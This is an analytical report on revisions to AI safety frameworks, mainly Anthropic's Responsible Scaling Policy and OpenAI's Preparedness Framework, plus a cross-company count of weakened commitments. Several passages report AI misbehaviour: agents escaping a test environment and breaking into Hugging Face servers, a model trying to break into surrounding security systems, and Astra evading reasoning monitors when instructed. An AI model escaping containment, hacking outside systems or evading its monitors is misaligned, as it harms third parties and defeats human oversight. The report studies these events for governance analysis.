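The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the requirement to defend a model against the skilled staff who work on it just before it would have applied. Such defenses are expensive and slow the staff's research. ACGIH's committee did something similar when it raised a lead limit that many industries had found hard to meet. A more innocent explanation is that people notice the flaws in a standard when they are about to apply it.

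Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule that out. This is evidence against industry bias, since a company trying to do as little as possible would have waited for proof.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards the company plans to have whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

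Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether a pause by one company would backfire depends on how much it increases the risk from the others. Suppose Anthropic's models add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe and four less careful rivals add 0.2 points each, for a total of 0.9. If Anthropic stops and its customers move to the rivals, increasing the risk from each by a quarter, the total rises to 1 point. If the rivals' risk does not depend on how many customers they have, the total falls to 0.8.

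The argument is strongest for weapons. An attacker needs only one poorly guarded model, so a pause by the most careful company would not help much. The argument is weaker for the risk that a model might sabotage the company building it. If Anthropic stopped building such a model, that risk would disappear, and customers who switched to a rival would not recreate it there.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the escape clause would already have covered it. What version 3.0 changed was the default. Previously the company had to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Now it promises to delay development only in two situations:

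- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match their safeguards, and delay until it does.

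Neither situation applies in a close race that includes one careless or secretive rival, which is also the kind of race where companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but Anthropic already had that freedom.

Version 3.0 changed the highest level of security from an obligation for Anthropic to a recommendation for the industry. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 recommends roughly the same level, using a scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself planned "moonshot" research projects on security.

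The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments, records the progress of this work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that its staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that it could feasibly cut its systems off from outside networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of a highly secure working environment, but without equally strong physical security.

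So Anthropic's own list contains mostly what it has achieved or expects to achieve, while the recommendations contain what it thinks safety requires. Roach and Rappaport found that chemical limits had also followed what industry could already do. But ACGIH's committee presented its limits as if they were based on health alone, whereas Anthropic published both lists, so readers can see how much they differ.

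### A broken promise, or a more honest policy

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The company answers that it had always intended the policy to be a "living document", and every version did allow for revision. But a promise to pause is valuable only if it holds when pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic had also benefited from its reputation for restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He does not name the promise to pause as one of those practices, but a company that has gained staff by making commitments should do more than record the change when it withdraws one.

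Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had argued for policies of this kind before joining, defended the change on different grounds. He argued that severe consequences for declaring a threshold crossed discourage staff from declaring it, so a strict commitment can lead them to measure leniently. In his view, a company that does not have to stop can be more candid about what its models can do.

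The German loan records support the first half of this argument, because banks reported less risk where doing so saved them capital. But Karnofsky's argument is also an insider's admission that a company's financial stake can distort its safety judgements, as critics of practitioner priority allege. One possible remedy is for the company to make declaring a threshold crossed less burdensome, and the other is for people with no stake to make the declaration. Version 3.0 relied mainly on the first.

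Events under the old policy only partly fit Karnofsky's account. Anthropic did activate ASL-3 without proof that it had to, but by then the safeguards were ready and no pause was needed. A model that crossed a threshold before the required safeguards existed would have been a harder case, but this never happened before Anthropic changed the rule.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gave version 3.0 of the policy a mixed assessment. That seems right, because Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitment but took on new disclosure duties.

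### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards, whether the company thinks it has crossed any threshold, and why the benefits justify going ahead. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors. This requirement partly protects against the "boiling frog" problem. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

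Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether the threshold has been crossed. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are that serious. Since version 3.2, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

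Reviewers must meet three criteria:

- They need significant experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead.
- They need incentives to be candid. A team is unsuitable if its revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
- The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their managers, may have neither a financial interest nor a close personal relationship with anyone there, which means family, romance or a shared home.

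These criteria are stricter than those of many medical panels that Moynihan and colleagues studied. They also address the adviser who works for every leading company, although a team that gets most of its income from AI developers could still pass because of the word "entirely". They do not exclude friends or former colleagues, although Kwak worries about such relationships.

The Trust's powers are also limited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026) on the company's prospectus for investors, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust had not requested an outside review for the August 2026 Risk Report.

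METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on whether models might act against the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a finding without being asked. The policy's terms for a full review are better because they restrict only the disclosure of confidential information.

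Before version 3.4, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the unredacted reports. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also means fewer people can notice when a public report leaves out something important.

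### Redefining the automated-research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI systems that do AI research more often than any other. If models can greatly speed up the development of better models, every other danger could arrive faster than safeguards can keep up.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | Models can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
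| 2.1 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds with different safeguards |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen without AI's help |

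Anthropic dropped the first of these thresholds just as models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

Crossing the threshold would have required little extra work from Anthropic, even though that sequence looks like a company moving a threshold to avoid crossing it. The required security was already in place. The other requirement was a written case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already started writing such cases voluntarily, and the new Risk Reports made them routine. In this instance, the safeguards remained after Anthropic removed the threshold.

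Version 3.0's replacement could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that AI had doubled the rate at which models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the second meaning, which is harder to meet. Doubling researchers' productivity does not make models improve twice as fast if researchers also need more computing power or if the remaining problems are harder.

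The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power for training, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

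That is a demanding standard if AI speeds up only the research. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of progress in methods in one year. But the standard may be less demanding than the previous one, because earlier versions put the average gain between 2018 and 2024 at around 35-fold a year, and doubling that pace would have meant a gain of more than a thousandfold. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, so it doesn't show whether version 3.1 raised or lowered the threshold in practice.

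The July 2026 change made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose that computing power has stopped growing and that the yearly gain would have fallen to threefold without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. This could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1. It does not under version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. If the gain in that period was ninefold a year, the company now needs to see or expect an 81-fold yearly gain.

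Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. The company therefore also raised the required likelihood of further acceleration. Version 3.1 required only that the trend's continuation "could lead to even greater acceleration", whereas version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely".

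The reasoning is coherent, but it makes the threshold a worse early warning. In the example, AI is already doubling the pace of progress, and only the shortage of computing power hides this. If new data centres ended the shortage and AI still doubled the pace, the yearly gain would jump from ninefold to 81-fold even though the models had no new abilities. The company would have had no earlier trigger for preparing. Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none.

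By comparison, the May 2026 change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons did not obviously raise or lower it. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. The capability requirement seems harder to meet than before, and the damage requirement is easier.

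### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of one week after version 3.4 took effect. The public version, published in August, concluded that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so the threshold had not been crossed.

The company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

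Few cases of possible bias allow a direct comparison of how one company described the same evidence in public and in private. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out the staff's doubt, which made the company look further from the threshold than they thought it might be. The German banks' estimates were similarly least reliable where a small difference mattered most to the bank.

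METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The METR researchers had looked at the private figures and had no stake in Anthropic's revenue, so it would be wrong to infer that the company hid a crossing.

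By the autumn the answer was changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized its central finding: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

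Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

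### Declaring the threshold crossed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on an acceleration it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

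This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Nine months after the company removed the most burdensome consequence of crossing a threshold, it declared a threshold crossed before the policy strictly required it to. But the declaration did not clearly go against the company's interest, because other incentives had also changed. A company about to sell shares can face legal claims if it conceals a serious risk, and it may also gain from telling investors that its research is speeding up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan.

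Some of the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic planned to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats by 1 January 2027, and a broad set of security improvements was due in July 2027. Under version 3.4, the company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". A comparable finding under version 2.2 would have required security against theft by states, and a pause if Anthropic lacked it.

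On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei announced these steps alongside proposals for legislation, but still rejected a general pause in AI development.

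Holding back a product costs money, so this is the clearest case in the policy's history of insiders acting against their commercial interest. It also shows that the company still paused after dropping its promise to do so. But the 2023 policy tied a pause to safeguards that outsiders could look up, and the pause was to last until they were in place. In November 2026 the company decided for itself when to stop and was free to decide when to resume.

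## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, none of its models had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI faced that harder case in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that a model called Astra had reached the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI has revised its framework less often than Anthropic has revised its own. It published a beta version in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. It announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again, but does not appear to have published a third version since.

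### From four levels to two

In the beta, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

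OpenAI dropped the two lower risk levels, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work. This loosened little, because the line between medium and high was the one that could stop a release. The bigger change was to the test for a dangerous model's safeguards, which must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that this wording would fit any level of danger. Insiders decide what it means in practice. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

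Version 2 was stricter in other ways. ailabwatch points out that the beta had only one sentence on the danger that a model might itself work against people. Under version 2, OpenAI needs safeguards against this danger before it widely uses a model with High hacking ability internally.

OpenAI also moved self-replication to a list of abilities that it studies without setting thresholds. Anthropic had downgraded its own self-replication threshold six months earlier. The two companies did not work in isolation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports and Meta's framework as a source for its own criteria.

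### Persuasion leaves the framework

A model reached the beta's critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. Version 2 has no persuasion threshold. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

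Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society must also respond but found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. OpenAI's point about severe harm is weak. The models of 2025 may not have been persuasive enough to cause thousands of deaths, but a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest probably would be, and thresholds exist to prepare for such models. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons.

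The subject returned in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, OpenAI (2026) announced. The new document lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk but sets no threshold for it, because OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Three differences between the documents matter most here:

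| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Persuasion | Four levels | Left to other policies | Listed as a risk, without tiers |
| Lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker | No provision | Allowed under conditions | No provision |

The 2026 document also defines catastrophe at a much lower level of harm, and now counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But its top tier for hacking repeats version 2's Critical threshold almost word for word, and its middle tier for biological weapons repeats version 2's High threshold. OpenAI reduced the financial damage that counts as catastrophic by a factor of hundreds without moving these capability thresholds, so its definition of catastrophe seems to have little influence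 on where they are.

### A rule tied to competitors

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
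- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's poorly guarded model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The clause resembles the escape clause Anthropic had added six months earlier, though Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found no such clause in the beta version of OpenAI's framework. They also suggest a motive that neither company gives, which is that safeguards take time and money and can put a careful company at a disadvantage.

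The third condition limits how far safeguards can fall. If every developer followed OpenAI's clause, none could go below the weakest safeguards already in use, because each would have to keep its own stronger than its rival's. But a single careless company that ignored the rule could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its level. Williams and colleagues describe this as letting the least responsible company set the industry's baseline.

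Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already posed by other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, and no such conditions apply here. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement or announcing anything. An outsider would have trouble telling whether this had happened.

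### How a moving baseline loosens a standard

A baseline that includes rivals' models can lead to the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up over successive releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, examines this problem. The increases can also compound. Suppose each release carries 10 percent more risk than the one before, the most allowed, and then becomes the new baseline. The second release carries 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the original risk, and the tenth carries 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times. Every release passes, though the second would have failed against the original baseline.

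Whether a 2.6-fold increase in risk matters depends on the initial risk. A yearly risk of one in a million would grow to 2.6 in a million, which most people would tolerate, but a yearly risk of 1 percent would grow to 2.6 percent. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stating the increase in absolute terms. They note that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

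OpenAI's biological threshold does not drift in this way, because it is defined by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. The safeguards required after a model crosses the threshold can drift, because OpenAI has not specified the date from which it would measure a "meaningful" increase in overall risk. If it compared the risk after each reduction in safeguards only with the risk just before, it could keep making small reductions indefinitely, whereas if it measured from April 2025, the combined increase in risk would eventually count as meaningful.

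### When a competitor is a fair baseline

The argument for matching a rival is strongest when attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 99 of them, while the safeguards on a rival's equally capable model would stop only 90. If all 100 know this and can easily switch, ten will succeed whatever OpenAI does. If none of them would switch, and OpenAI lowers its safeguards to stop 95, the number who succeed rises from one to five, even though OpenAI is still more protective than its rival.

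Williams and colleagues argue that for misuse not to increase, attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, and models with different strengths can help with different parts of an attack.

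These conditions come closest to holding when a rival has published an equally capable model for anyone to download. Spending heavily to prevent the theft of a similar model then achieves little, because thieves can get one for free. Williams and colleagues note that the European code of practice appears to allow this comparison for security against theft, but find it less clear whether it does so for other safeguards.

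A competitor's model is a poor baseline for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of users. It is an even worse baseline for the risk that a model escapes human control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, adding a second roughly doubles the chance. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

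Even where a comparison would be fair, companies may not be able to make it accurately, because they struggle to measure their own models and rivals keep some safeguards secret. An OpenAI employee who underestimates a rival's safeguards will conclude that OpenAI can relax its own, and has a commercial reason to make that mistake. The requirement to confirm the facts rigorously helps only if someone without that commercial interest can check the result, and version 2 does not require an outside check. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its four main announcements about Astra.

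### Astra reaches the top threshold

Under version 2, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

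OpenAI explained on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that more testing had confirmed this. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

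The definition requires a model to defeat "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI described covered only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these were too few, but it treated the definition as met, which is evidence against lenient measurement. The rating may also have had some commercial value, because Astra's ability to find flaws appeals to customers who want to fix them.

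#### What OpenAI did next

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified these in April 2025. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it judged Astra under the April 2025 version.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and other work continued under stricter controls. This satisfied the rule only if those controls counted as a Critical standard, and OpenAI decided whether they did.

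Some of the delay came instead from an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, was still on hold. It also estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent. These measures were a real burden, but nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the threshold alone, without a public and embarrassing break-in.

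OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The company had strengthened the safeguards but had not changed the definition of Critical. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

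The best evidence against bias in OpenAI's record is that insiders found that their own model had crossed the highest threshold, announced it before they were certain, and accepted delays. But they also wrote the standard for a Critical model's safeguards while preparing that model for sale. The committee that set chemical limits tended to choose levels that industry had already achieved, and a company that decides in a few weeks which safeguards are sufficient faces the same temptation to choose what it has already achieved.

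The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. In one test, when given a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. In *Safety overview* (2026), it disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra was less likely to break rules. Publishing these findings suggests that OpenAI was not hiding bad news, but readers had to take its word that the remaining risk was low enough.

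### The October 2026 dismissals

Within a month of the release, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

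OpenAI and the researchers gave different accounts of the dismissals, according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

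In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also feared that the company's communication about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

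Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can share information in good faith as part of the job and still break a rule about how to share it. Chan reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was or whether the company would have treated a similar breach on another subject the same way. There is also no public sign that the dispute was about where to set a threshold. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's thresholds are biased.

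It is better evidence about what giving practitioners priority means when they disagree. All three researchers were insiders, and at least one worked on monitoring, the safeguard OpenAI had just admitted was becoming less reliable. But a legislator who asks OpenAI for its experts' view will normally hear from people its executives choose. Under version 2, employees can report concerns internally and request summaries of test results, but the company's leaders still decide. Carmen Segarra's bosses at the New York Fed had the same power over her findings about Goldman Sachs.

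Dissenters can be wrong too, since a safety researcher's standing can depend on the danger being serious, and a researcher who was dismissed may have a grievance. Their disagreement is still useful because it shows which of the company's judgements an outside evaluator should check first. Evaluators can use this guidance only if staff can talk to them without risking their jobs.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. It published protocols for the assessors' discussions with employees and for settling disputes. Because of the dismissals, employees have reason to read those protocols closely before telling METR anything their managers would not want it to know.

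## Twelve developers' frameworks compared across revisions

Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened some of their rules and tightened others, so any history of their frameworks depends partly on which changes its author picks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) avoids that choice by counting every material change in twelve revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it three times out of four. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not describe most of the changes precisely.

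### How Zhu counted the changes

Twelve developers had frameworks, and Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of each. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu could not compare versions for the other five, which included Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

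The seven companies had made 19 revisions, and Zhu's main results cover 12 of them. They leave out Google DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's smaller ones. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of those six, so the figures on disclosure omit the most fully disclosed revisions.

Zhu compared commitments, meaning statements that the company will, intends to or even may follow some practice. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new version that dealt with the same practice, then classified the commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the new version as additions. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

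A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength was not. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" was also material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" was not, because an example only illustrates a rule.

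Zhu then compared each material change with what the company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if a reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the company published an account that did not mention it even in general terms. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, the "silent revision rate" has two forms:

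- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 24/42, or 57 percent, and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 24 percent.

### How many commitments became weaker

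| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 47 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 17 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 | 57 | 67% |
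| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 66 | 43 | 22 | No account published |

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75 percent) of the 306 existing commitments they materially changed. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out. But Zhu flagged 54 changes as going in both directions, and counting all of them as stronger instead of weaker would lower the share to about 58 percent.

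The companies also made 173 new commitments. Counting these, the 230 losses are 48 percent of all 479 material changes. This lower figure matters because tracing commitments forward from an old version will find losses whenever a company rewrites its framework. For example, if a company replaces four of its ten commitments with four different ones that are just as demanding, all four changes to existing commitments are removals, a rate of 100 percent, even though the framework is as strict as before.

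Not every addition is a gain, however. A statement that a company "may" do something counts as a new commitment, and a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision alone. Zhu also warns that the count overstates Naver's additions, because its 2024 framework is public only as a short English summary.

Neither percentage is weighted by the importance of each commitment. Anthropic had promised to delay deployment until safeguards were ready. In version 2.0 of its policy, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now reviews it at least every twelve. Each change counts as one weakened commitment in Zhu's data, although the first could determine whether a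 dangerous model reaches the public.

The count also depends on how a company words its promises. Meta's framework now describes in detail what its safety reports will contain, and each promised item can count as a commitment. Another company could promise an equally thorough report in one sentence and be credited with a single commitment.

### What the companies disclosed

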